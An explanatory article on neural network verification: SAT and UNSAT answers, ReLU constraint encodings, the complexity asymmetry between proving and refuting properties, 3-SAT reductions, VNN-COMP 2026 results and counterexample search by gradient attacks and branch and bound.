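# Why proving a neural network property takes longer than refuting it, and how solvers check whether two networks are equivalent

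## What does a neural network verifier decide, and what do SAT and UNSAT mean?

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained neural network and a claim about its behaviour, called a property, and tries to determine whether the claim holds for every input in some set. Testing cannot settle this, because it runs the network only on particular inputs, and there are infinitely many more between any two of them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's prototype contains 45 small networks, each of which turns five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, into scores for five possible manoeuvres. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this did not prove that the networks never give wrong advice.

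A verifier has two definite answers, SAT ("satisfiable") and UNSAT ("unsatisfiable"). If it reaches neither before the time limit, the run ends in a timeout. SAT means the property fails and UNSAT means it holds, because the solver receives the negation of the property. Newcomers tend to read the two words the wrong way round.

### A network as a set of constraints

Most verification methods assume that the network uses the ReLU activation function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies ReLU. The output neurons here compute only the weighted sum.

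Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and with two hidden neurons and one output:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Its largest possible output is 2, for instance at x1 = 1, x2 = 0. A solver does not treat these lines as instructions to run from top to bottom. It treats them as constraints, and it helps to give the inputs of the two ReLUs names of their own, z1 and z2:

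```
−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1        −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
z1 = x1 + x2       z2 = x1 − x2
h1 = ReLU(z1)      h2 = ReLU(z2)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Any choice of values for the seven variables that satisfies every line is one possible run of the network. The lines have no direction, so a solver can start from a constraint on y and work back towards the inputs. Katz and colleagues split each ReLU into such a pair of variables, one connected to the layer before and one to the layer after. This separates the bounds and equations, which are linear, from the harder ReLU lines, which are not. The simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear constraints, handles the bounds and equations very efficiently.

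### Why the query describes the violation

This list does not yet include the property. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write a property as the implication that if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. This is a claim about every input, but a constraint solver looks for a single assignment. Suppose the property is that y stays below 2.5, and someone adds "y < 2.5" to the constraints. The solver returns SAT with, say, x1 = x2 = 0, which shows only that the property holds for that one input.

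So the query contains the opposite condition, y ≥ 2.5. An assignment that satisfies the query gives a counterexample, an allowed input on which the network breaks the property. If no assignment satisfies the query, the property holds on the whole input set.

For the small network, the query y ≥ 1.5 is SAT. The input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 gives z1 = z2 = 1, then h1 = h2 = 1, then y = 2. Running the network once confirms this. The query y ≥ 2.5 is UNSAT, since y never exceeds 2. Even a million runs with outputs below 2.5 would not prove this. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) write in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that a verifier has to prove that no counterexample can exist, "and not simply that none could be found".

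The convention is standard across the field. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the current version of the file format for verification queries. A query declares one or more networks (two, for example, to check whether they are equivalent) and lists assertions. It is satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions true at once. The weights stay in a separate file, so that the solver works on the same file that will later run in practice. The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, follows the same convention. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, each specification defines what a counterexample is, and proving the specification unsatisfiable proves the property.

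The ACAS Xu experiments of Katz and colleagues produced every kind of outcome. They proved that one network advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left (UNSAT). The solver found a counterexample (SAT) to the property that, when the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network either repeats that advice or gives the all-clear. It timed out on the property that a network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

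Whether UNSAT is good news or SAT is bad news depends on whether the network should have the property. For example, on 35 networks Reluplex found inputs for which the all-clear got the worst score of the five possible advisories, although the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues report that this turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn even when the other aircraft is far away.

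### Local robustness

A common property is local robustness, which means that a classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a distance ε of a given input x0. A classifier usually scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the input set contains every x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε, and the output condition is that the right class scores higher than every other class. Distance often means the largest change in any single coordinate of the input (the ℓ∞ norm), because the input set is then a box, which linear bounds can describe. An input in this set violates the property if any wrong class scores at least as high as the right one.

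The small network can also serve as a classifier that labels an input "high" when y ≥ 1.5 and "low" otherwise. At the origin y is 0, so the label is "low". The square of allowed inputs is the set of points within distance 1 of the origin, so the query y ≥ 1.5 is a local robustness query with ε = 1, and SAT means that the classifier is not robust at that distance. If both inputs may only vary between −ε and ε, the largest output is 2ε, so the query is UNSAT when ε is below 0.75.

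Katz and colleagues did much the same with one ACAS Xu network, at five input points and five distances. Three of the points were robust at every distance they tried, up to 0.1. At the other two, the answer was SAT for 0.05 and UNSAT for 0.025, so the limit of robustness lies between those distances, and further queries could narrow the range. A local robustness result applies to one point and one distance, and doesn't guarantee that the network is robust around other points.

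### Soundness, completeness and timeouts

A sound verifier never reports UNSAT when a counterexample exists. A complete verifier would decide every query given unlimited time and memory. Some of the entrants that Ladner and colleagues describe clearly have only one of these qualities.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, looks for a counterexample by gradient search and then computes bounds that are guaranteed to contain the outputs. If the bounds exclude a violation, it returns "unsat", and otherwise "unknown". The method is sound but incomplete, because the bounds can be too loose to prove a true property. SobolBox samples many inputs, refines the promising ones and reports "unsat" if the range of outputs it has reached excludes a violation, but the real range may be wider. On the small network, a sampler might reach 1.97 and then wrongly report UNSAT for y ≥ 1.99. SobolBox's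 own description calls its "unsat" results "high-confidence but unsound".

Authors define soundness and completeness differently. Liu and colleagues treat termination, the guarantee that the solver finishes, as a separate requirement. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) includes an answer in finite time in its definition of completeness, and its definition of soundness also requires every reported counterexample to be genuine. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a method complete if it confirms every true property. By that definition, a plain search for counterexamples that returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete but not sound.

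Verifiers usually reason about the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network computes with rounded floating-point numbers. Szász and colleagues also prove that a verifier that is sound for the real-valued network is not necessarily sound for the deployed one.

A timeout means that the solver reached its time limit without an answer. A complete solver that times out might have answered with more time, whether a minute or a year, but SuperSimple returns "unknown" when its method has finished and has nothing more to try. In VNN-COMP, the people who propose a benchmark set the time limit for each instance. A correct answer there earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns none, so a tool scores better by returning "unknown" than by guessing.

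### Counting the size of a query

The small network has 7 variables (x1, x2, z1, z2, h1, h2, y), 3 equations and 2 ReLU constraints. The same count works for any fully connected network, that is, one in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. Each input and each output needs one variable, and each ReLU needs two. Each ReLU also needs an equation for its weighted sum, as does each output. With n inputs, N ReLUs and m outputs this gives

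- n + 2N + m variables,
- N + m equations,
- N ReLU constraints.

An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs and 5 outputs, which gives 610 variables, 305 equations and 300 ReLU constraints. These counts exclude bounds on single variables, such as −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 or y ≥ 1.5.

Other encodings of the same network give other numbers. Reluplex adds a helper variable for every equation, so the small network would have 10 variables there instead of 7. Bunel and colleagues describe an encoding for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), linear optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. It gives each ReLU an extra variable δ that is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities replace the ReLU constraint. Since z1 lies between −2 and 2, the inequalities for the first ReLU are

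```
h1 ≥ 0      h1 ≤ 2·δ1
h1 ≥ z1     h1 ≤ z1 + 2·(1 − δ1)
```

They force h1 to be 0 when δ1 = 0 and to equal z1 when δ1 = 1. The small network now has 9 variables, 3 equations, 8 inequalities and no ReLU constraints.

The number of variables can change even within one tool. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver whose preprocessing adds auxiliary variables, merges variables that turn out to be equal, eliminates constants and drops any ReLU that the bounds already fix as active or inactive. The number of variables left therefore depends on the input set as well as the network. A VNN-LIB file need only declare inputs and outputs, which makes 3 variables for the small network. Ladner and colleagues give network sizes in parameters, about 13,000 for ACAS Xu, but parameters are the weights and constants inside the equations, not variables of the query. Comparing variable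 counts between two tools means little without knowing how each tool encodes the network.

### Activation patterns

A ReLU is active when it passes its input and inactive when it outputs zero. An activation pattern records the state of every ReLU. Once a pattern is fixed, only linear constraints remain, because an active ReLU becomes h = z with z ≥ 0 and an inactive one becomes h = 0 with z ≤ 0. The small network has four patterns.

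| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs with this pattern | Output | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | y = 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | y = x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | y = x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | y = 0 | 0 |

The two diagonals of the input square cut it into four triangles, one per pattern, and the network is a linear function on each triangle. A solver needs only one row with a solution to answer y ≥ 1.5, but if it answers y ≥ 2.5 by going through the patterns, it has to rule out all four.

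Each ReLU has two states, so N ReLUs allow at most 2^N patterns. For the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10^90, though many of those patterns may never occur on any input. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives the exact number that occur for a single hidden layer whose weights are in general position, as random weights are. With n inputs and N ReLUs, it is the sum of the binomial coefficients "N choose i" for i from 0 to n. Two inputs and two ReLUs give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 patterns, as in the table. Two inputs and ten ReLUs give 56, compared with the upper limit of 1,024.

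For deeper networks with random weights, Hanin and Rolnick estimate an average of at most about N^n/n! patterns when ReLUs far outnumber inputs. For ACAS Xu, that is roughly 2 × 10^10. This is only a rough guide because the ACAS Xu networks are trained, though Hanin and Rolnick found that training on images of handwritten digits hardly changed the counts on two-dimensional slices of the input space. Solving twenty billion linear problems at a millisecond each would take about 230 days, so solvers use branch and bound, which splits cases only where necessary, instead of checking every pattern. When a network has at least as many inputs as ReLUs, the bound is again 2^N. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so any complete solver can be expected to have a poor worst case.

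## Why does complexity theory treat the two answers differently?

Complexity theory studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with its size. Polynomial growth, such as N² or N³, counts as manageable, while exponential growth, such as 2^N, does not. Every known complete verifier needs exponential time in the worst case, whichever answer it returns. The two answers differ in how hard it is to convince someone who did not run the solver that the answer is correct.

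NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning evidence whose length and checking time are at most polynomial in the size of the problem. The definition doesn't limit how long it takes to find the certificate. In coNP, every "no" has a short certificate instead. For a verification query, "yes" is SAT and "no" is UNSAT. Verification is in NP. Most complexity theorists would be very surprised if it were also in coNP, but nobody has proved that it isn't.

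### A short certificate for SAT

The obvious certificate for SAT is the counterexample. Katz and colleagues used it in 2017 to argue that the problem is in NP, since one can guess an input, run the network on it and check the output. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found a gap in this argument. Inputs are real numbers, and the argument does not limit how many digits a counterexample might need. If every counterexample for some network had exponentially many digits, a checker could not read the certificate in polynomial time.

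Their repair uses the activation pattern as the certificate, which takes one bit per ReLU. With the pattern fixed, only a linear program remains, which known algorithms solve in polynomial time. For the two-ReLU network of the previous section and the query y ≥ 1.5, the certificate could be "active, active". The checker then looks for a solution of

```
−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1      −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
x1 + x2 ≥ 0      x1 − x2 ≥ 0
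2·x1 ≥ 1.5
```

and finds, for instance, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

The counterexample is a valid certificate after all. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, an expanded version of the first paper, Sälzer and Lange (2022) derive the missing limit on its length from their own proof. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, a standard result guarantees that it has one with only polynomially many digits. The weights in a network file are rational, so every SAT query has a counterexample short enough to write down. The expanded version also extends the argument from ReLU to any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces.

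### What a certificate for UNSAT has to cover

Showing that one pattern has no solution rules out only that pattern, and an UNSAT certificate has to deal with all of them. For a single pattern, a short proof always exists. Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, concerns systems that have no solution. It guarantees that one can multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers, add them up and get an absurdity such as 0 ≥ 0.5. The multipliers are the proof, and checking it takes one addition. For the two-ReLU network and the query y ≥ 2.5, the full set looks like this:

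| Pattern | Inequalities, with their multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| active, active | 2·x1 ≥ 2.5 (×1), −x1 ≥ −1 (×2) | 0 ≥ 0.5 |
| active, inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5 (×1), −x1 ≥ −1 (×1), −x2 ≥ −1 (×1) | 0 ≥ 0.5 |
| inactive, active | x1 − x2 ≥ 2.5 (×1), −x1 ≥ −1 (×1), x2 ≥ −1 (×1) | 0 ≥ 0.5 |
| inactive, inactive | 0 ≥ 2.5 (×1) | 0 ≥ 2.5 |

Each row is short, but the table needs one for every pattern, and for an ACAS Xu network nobody could store them all.

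One argument often covers several rows. If the first ReLU is inactive, y equals h2, which is at most 2 whatever state the second ReLU is in, so a single line replaces the last two rows. The query y ≥ 4.5 needs only one line in total, because each ReLU outputs at most 2, so y is at most 4. Many UNSAT queries have such short proofs, and some solvers write them to a proof file, but no known method produces a short proof for every UNSAT query.

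If every UNSAT verification query had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP. Any formula of propositional logic can be turned into a verification query that is UNSAT exactly when no truth assignment satisfies the formula, so a short certificate for the query would also certify that the formula has no solution. Every problem in NP translates into such formulas, so every "no" answer in NP would have a short certificate too. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

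### From a logic formula to a network

The translation starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses, each containing three literals (variables or negated variables). The problem is to decide whether some assignment makes at least one literal true in every clause. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, translating it into verification in polynomial time is enough to show that verification is NP-hard.

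Katz and colleagues did this with small pieces of network that they called gadgets. True is 1, false is 0, and the network has one input per variable:

```
not(x)           = 1 − x
or(a, b, c)      = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
and(c1, ..., cm) = c1 + ... + cm
```

If all three literals of a clause are 0, the or-gadget gives 1 − 1 = 0. If one or more are 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the gadget gives exactly 1. The and-gadget adds up the values of the m clauses, so the query is whether the network can output m. Sälzer and Lange illustrate this with the formula (X0 ∨ X1 ∨ X2) ∧ (¬X0 ∨ X1 ∨ ¬X2) ∧ (¬X1 ∨ X2 ∨ X3), where ∨ means "or", ∧ "and" and ¬ "not". Setting X1 and X2 to true satisfies all three clauses, so the network then outputs 3.

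The trouble is that a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. With every input at ½, every literal is ½, every clause adds up to 1.5, and every or-gadget gives 1. The query would be SAT for any formula at all. To prevent this, Katz and colleagues attached one more gadget to each input x,

```
z = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)
```

with a very small ε, and required z to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that this forces x to within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange refute the claim with x = 2ε, which gives z = 0 and so passes. They add that for any ε up to ½, every x between 0 and 1 passes. The gadget excludes nothing, so the input with ½ everywhere gets through and the construction answers SAT for unsatisfiable formulas too.

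Their replacement is

```
z = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½
```

with the requirement z = 0. The two ReLUs together give the distance between x and ½, which equals ½ only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues also fixed the gadget, in a slightly different way, in a later extended version of their article. According to Sälzer and Lange, that version still has the gap about the number of digits. None of this threatened the theorem, and they write themselves that there was never a reason to doubt it. Still, for about four years the field's standard reference for NP-completeness had a hole in each half of its proof.

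### How simple can a hard network be?

The repaired reduction already produces shallow networks, and Sälzer and Lange push it down to a single hidden layer and a single output. For n variables and m clauses the network computes

```
y =   sum over variables of  ReLU(½ − xi) + ReLU(xi − ½)
    − sum over clauses of    ReLU(1 − sum of the clause's literals)
```

The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the query is whether y can equal n/2. Each of the n variables contributes at most ½ to y, and contributes ½ only if its input is 0 or 1. At such inputs, each clause subtracts 1 if all its literals are false and nothing otherwise. So y reaches n/2 only at an input that encodes a satisfying assignment. The network has 2n + m ReLUs.

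A formula with two variables is enough to see it work (with two literals per clause, to keep it short). Take (X1 ∨ X2) ∧ (¬X1 ∨ X2) ∧ (X1 ∨ ¬X2). Only the assignment with both variables true satisfies it, and at x1 = x2 = 1 the output is ½ + ½ − 0 = 1, which is n/2, so the query is SAT. Now add the clause (¬X1 ∨ ¬X2). No assignment satisfies all four clauses, and the output simplifies to

```
y = −| |x1 − ½| − |x2 − ½| |
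```

which never rises above 0. The query y = 1 is UNSAT. One extra ReLU has flipped the answer.

Restricting a network to few connections or coarse weights doesn't make the worst case easy either. The problem stays NP-hard if the network contains only ReLUs and each takes input from at most two others. It also stays NP-hard if every weight and constant is one of three values: zero, one negative number and one positive number.

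Limiting the number of ReLUs does help. If a network has at most k of them, a solver can check each of the 2^k activation patterns with one linear program, which takes polynomial time for a fixed k. With k = 20, that is about a million linear programs, however many inputs the network has.

### Why hardness applies to both answers

Complexity theory does not guarantee that a solver will find a counterexample quickly when one exists. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but the reduction shows that finding one is as hard as finding a satisfying assignment of a 3-SAT formula.

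Suppose a solver is guaranteed to find a counterexample within T steps on every SAT query of a given size, and T can be calculated beforehand. The same solver can also settle every UNSAT query of that size, because if it has found no counterexample after T steps, none exists. So for the hardest queries of each size, neither answer can be much faster to reach than the other.

On individual queries, the difference can be anything from negligible to enormous. For example, the crudest complete algorithm tries the M activation patterns in random order, solving a linear program for each, until it finds a counterexample or runs out of patterns. An UNSAT query requires all M tries, while a SAT query in which k patterns contain a counterexample takes (M + 1)/(k + 1) tries on average. If only one pattern contains a counterexample, that average is about half of M, so the UNSAT answer takes about twice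 as long. If one pattern in a thousand does, the algorithm finds a counterexample after about a thousand tries on average, even when M has ninety digits.

Practical solvers do not enumerate like this, and their shortcuts can favour either answer. The query y ≥ 4.5 above took one line to refute, while a solver can reach its time limit before finding a counterexample in a tiny part of a large input set. Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, applies the same rules to every query, without being told whether to aim for SAT or UNSAT. It repairs violated constraints, guesses the state of a ReLU when it gets stuck, and backtracks if the guess leads to a contradiction. Every SAT answer has a short certificate, and some UNSAT answers probably do not. This does not make every UNSAT query slower than every SAT query, so how much slower UNSAT queries usually are has to be measured.

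### Networks with few inputs

The reductions above need one network input for every logical variable, so they produce hard queries only when the number of inputs grows. Many control networks have only a few inputs, such as ACAS Xu with five. For one hidden layer of N ReLUs and a fixed number n of inputs, the number of regions given by Hanin and Rolnick's formula in the previous section grows like N^n. A solver can list the regions that occur and solve one linear program in each, which takes polynomial time for fixed n. Adding a fixed number of layers raises the exponent but keeps the growth polynomial. The asymmetry between the answers then disappears in theory, since anyone who doubts an UNSAT answer can repeat the calculation in polynomial time.

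An algorithm that takes N^5 steps can still be slow in practice. Doubling the number of ReLUs multiplies the work by 32, and 300 ReLUs require about 2.4 × 10^12 steps. An algorithm whose running time grew like 2^n · N² would need only about three million steps for five inputs and 300 ReLUs, because the number of inputs would no longer be the exponent of N. Researchers use parameterised complexity, the branch of the theory that studies how difficulty depends on one chosen feature of a problem, to investigate whether algorithms of this kind exist.

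Simple enumeration appears to be close to the best possible way to verify a ReLU network, in terms of how running time depends on the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves hardness for several basic questions about these networks and concludes that enumeration is "basically best possible" in this respect. Some of these questions amount to finding the point of largest norm in a zonotope, a shape made by adding line segments together. Lower bounds like this, much like the belief that NP differs from coNP, rest on unproven assumptions about the hardness of other problems, though most of the field accepts them.

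The paper leaves open how a network's depth affects the difficulty of a natural test problem, deciding whether the network ever outputs a positive value. Researchers rank problems that seem to resist the faster kind of algorithm in a series of classes called the W-hierarchy. Each extra layer might move the test problem up one class, but nobody knows whether it does, and even the two-layer case has no exact place in the ranking yet.

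The paper offers little general advice for practitioners. They could assume a structure that keeps the number of linear regions small, train the network to be easy to verify, or choose an architecture such as an input-convex network, whose output is a convex function of its input. Each of these options changes the network. For arbitrary ReLU networks, the hardness results make a much better worst case unlikely.

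### The reduction as a benchmark

VNN-COMP 2026 included a benchmark called SAT ReLU that was built on this reduction. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the description by Edoardo Manino, who proposed the benchmark as a test for bugs in verifiers. He generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas, so the correct answer to each of the 100 queries was known in advance. Each formula has v variables and c clauses, where v is between 2 and 100 and c is between v and 5v. Each network has v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs and two outputs. The first output, y1, reaches 1 if the inputs satisfy the formula, and the second, y2, is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. For each query, the verifier must determine whether some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. The time limits average about 100 seconds per query.

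| Tool | Counterexamples found (of 50) | UNSAT answers credited (of 50) | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 39 | 0 |
| ACT | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| NNV | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 34 | 31 | 14 |
| nnenum | 28 | 3 | 0 |
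| Agate | 0 | 1 | 42 |

NNV and n2v, two tools from Vanderbilt University, found every counterexample and proved none of the UNSAT cases, and ACT, from the University of New South Wales, proved one. For these three tools the two halves of the benchmark might as well be different problems. Yet four tools solved all 100 queries, and CORA did slightly better on the UNSAT half than on the SAT half. The lopsided scores therefore depend on the tool as well as on the answer. (Agate's row says nothing about difficulty, since its developer traced the invalid counterexamples to a late bug.)

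Part of the explanation may be the input that sets every variable to ½ in the one-layer network of Sälzer and Lange. This input satisfies every clause, and only the 2v ReLUs that force the inputs to 0 or 1 exclude it. Many tools begin a proof with a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows every behaviour of the network and possibly others. The input of each of these ReLUs ranges from −½ to ½, so the tightest linear upper limit on its output is ¼ at x = ½, where the true value is 0. The two ReLUs for each variable can then add up to ½, so in the relaxation y reaches n/2 for every 3-SAT formula, satisfiable or not. A tool that relaxes each ReLU separately therefore cannot prove any formula unsatisfiable this way until it starts splitting cases.

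If Manino's networks behave similarly, SuperSimple's 31 UNSAT answers are odd, because SuperSimple never splits. It also received 14 penalties, though the competition's count does not separate wrong answers from missing counterexamples. Queries of this type sit exactly on a boundary (n/2 is the largest value y can take), so a small rounding error could decide the answer. Counting those 31 answers as proofs would be unwise.

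The benchmark is weak evidence about worst cases. A random assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so if a formula has 100 variables and 100 clauses, on average about one assignment in 600,000 satisfies all of it. A program can try that many almost instantly. Ordinary logic solvers also solve random formulas with 100 variables in well under a second, whether or not a solution exists. NP-hardness is a claim about how the hardest formulas behave as they grow. The benchmark cannot show that growth because it stops at 100 variables, and it is even weaker evidence because four tools solve everything in it.

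The two halves probably differ in more than their answers. Random formulas with few clauses per variable nearly always have solutions, and those with many rarely do, so most of the satisfiable formulas probably have fewer clauses. Their networks would then be smaller and have more counterexamples to find. A cleaner test would pair satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas with the same v and c, at about 4.3 clauses per variable, where random 3-SAT is hardest, and raise v until the best tools began to fail.

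## How do solvers find counterexamples?

A counterexample is a single input, and a solver can stop once it finds one. Most tools therefore look for one before they try to prove anything. The search may not succeed quickly, but it takes little compute because it only runs the network forwards and backwards, as training does. If the search takes one second and the proof attempt takes 100 seconds, searching first saves time on average when it finds a counterexample in more than 1% of queries.

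Solvers usually search for counterexamples with methods from research on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a classifier misclassify it. Verification researchers call any search for a counterexample an attack, even when the network isn't a classifier. SuperSimple, a minimal baseline, starts with an attack. NNV runs the network on a fixed number of samples before it starts a proof, and Agate runs an attack and a proof attempt in parallel.

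A simple attack can find surprisingly many counterexamples. In Ladner and colleagues' results, SuperSimple found 33 on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small colour images. That was as many as any other tool found, although SuperSimple proved none of the true properties there. On ACAS Xu, it found 38 of the 47 counterexamples that exist. The CIFAR-100 result somewhat overstates how well the attack works, because the benchmark's proposers deliberately kept some queries with adversarial examples, which an attack had presumably found.

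### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a violation score, a number that is zero or more exactly when the input is a counterexample. For the query y ≥ 1.5 on the two-ReLU network, the score is y − 1.5. For a classifier, it can be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. The attack then goes as follows:

1. Pick a start point in the allowed set, usually at random.
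2. Run the network and compute the gradient of the violation score, which shows how the score changes when each input changes slightly.
3. Take a step in the direction that raises the score.
4. If the step leaves the allowed set, project back, that is, move to the nearest allowed point. In a box, this means clipping each coordinate to its limits.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the score reaches zero or the steps run out, then restart from a new point.
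6. Run the network on the final input to confirm the violation.

("Descent" refers to the same procedure seen from the other side, as lowering the margin by which the property holds.)

At the start point (0.5, 0), both ReLUs of the small network receive 0.5, so y = 1 and the score is −0.5. Both are active, so y = 2·x1 and its gradient is (2, 0). With a step size of 0.25, the attack moves to (1, 0), where y = 2, so the query is SAT after one step. With a step size of 0.5, the attack would overshoot to (1.5, 0), and the projection would bring it back to (1, 0).

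An attack that starts at (−0.5, 0) fails because both ReLUs are inactive there. The output y is 0 at every nearby point, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. This flat region covers a quarter of the input square. From the other three quarters, the gradient leads to a point where y = 2, given enough steps. Five random starts therefore all fail only about one time in a thousand, which is why attacks use restarts.

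Random sampling also works on this query, but less well. The inputs with y ≥ 1.5 fill about 14% of the square, so 20 uniform samples have about a 5% chance of all missing them. For y ≥ 1.99, the share falls to about 0.25% and the chance of missing rises to about 95%, whereas PGD does as well as before. Sampling gets much worse as the number of network inputs grows. If a counterexample needs each of 30 inputs to lie in a particular half of its range, only about one sample in a billion qualifies.

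Sampling has the advantage of not needing gradients. SobolBox samples from a Sobol sequence, whose points cover the input box more evenly than random points do.

All of these methods fail on the query y ≥ 2.5, however long they run. PGD keeps returning to y = 2, so a person might suspect that 2 is the maximum, but the attack can't rule out a higher peak at an input it hasn't tried.

### Checking the counterexample

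Rounding complicates the last step, running the network on the final input. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could turn an UNSAT query into a SAT one, so two tools could give contradictory answers and both be right.

In 2026, the organisers required the input to satisfy its limits exactly and recomputed the output in one fixed software environment. If the recomputed output misses its condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer can't be used to penalise a tool that reported UNSAT. For example, the query y ≥ 2.00005 on the small network is UNSAT, but a tool that submits (1, 0) would get full points, as would a tool that proves the property. The organisers describe the rule as a compromise.

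### Counterexamples from a complete search

If the attack fails, a complete solver searches the whole input set, and this search can also find counterexamples. Branch and bound, which the next section explains, splits the query into cases and uses a relaxation to calculate how badly the property could fail in each. This calculation also gives the input where the property fails worst under the relaxation, and the solver runs the real network on that input to check whether it is a counterexample.

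For the small network, a common relaxation allows y to reach 3 at x1 = 1, for instance at (1, 0), where the real output is 2. For the query y ≥ 1.5, this point is a real counterexample and the solver stops. For y ≥ 2.5, it is a false alarm, and the solver has to split the query into cases. If the solver keeps splitting until it has fixed every ReLU, the relaxation becomes exact and false alarms cannot occur, so a complete search will eventually find a counterexample if one exists.

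How soon a branch-and-bound solver finds a counterexample depends on the order in which it checks the cases. The classic method checks them in the order they were created. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, a tool that starts with the cases it estimates are most likely to contain a counterexample. In the paper's introductory example, Oliva checks five cases before it reaches a counterexample, compared with seven for the classic method.

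Oliva scores each unsettled case by

```
suspicion = λ · depth / K + (1 − λ) · p / p_min
```

Here depth is the number of ReLUs the solver has fixed, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, and p is the relaxation's lower limit on the margin by which the property holds. If p is positive, the property holds in that case. If p is negative, the relaxation allows a violation, and dividing p by p_min, the most negative value, puts violations on a common scale. Depth matters because a case with more fixed ReLUs has a tighter relaxation, so a violation that remains there is more likely to be real. The value of λ is 0.5. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, the depth term usually stays very small, so p probably has most of the influence.

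Oliva has two orderings. The greedy one always follows the more suspicious branch. This can go wrong if the suspicion score is misleading, so the other is based on simulated annealing, an optimisation method that explores widely at first and less over time. At each fork, it picks a branch by coin toss with probability exp(−d/T), and otherwise takes the more suspicious one. Here d is the difference in suspicion between the two branches, and T is a "temperature" that starts at 1 and falls by 1% per round. For d = 0.1, the chance of a coin toss is about 90% at the start and practically zero after 500 rounds.

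Zhang and colleagues tested both on 690 local robustness problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each image, the researchers looked for an ε at which settling the problem required splitting. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Network | ReLUs | Problems | Plain branch and bound | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
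|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 512 | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 1,024 | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 3,172 | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 112 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 87 |
| Total | | 690 | 276 | 307 | 343 | 539 | 510 |

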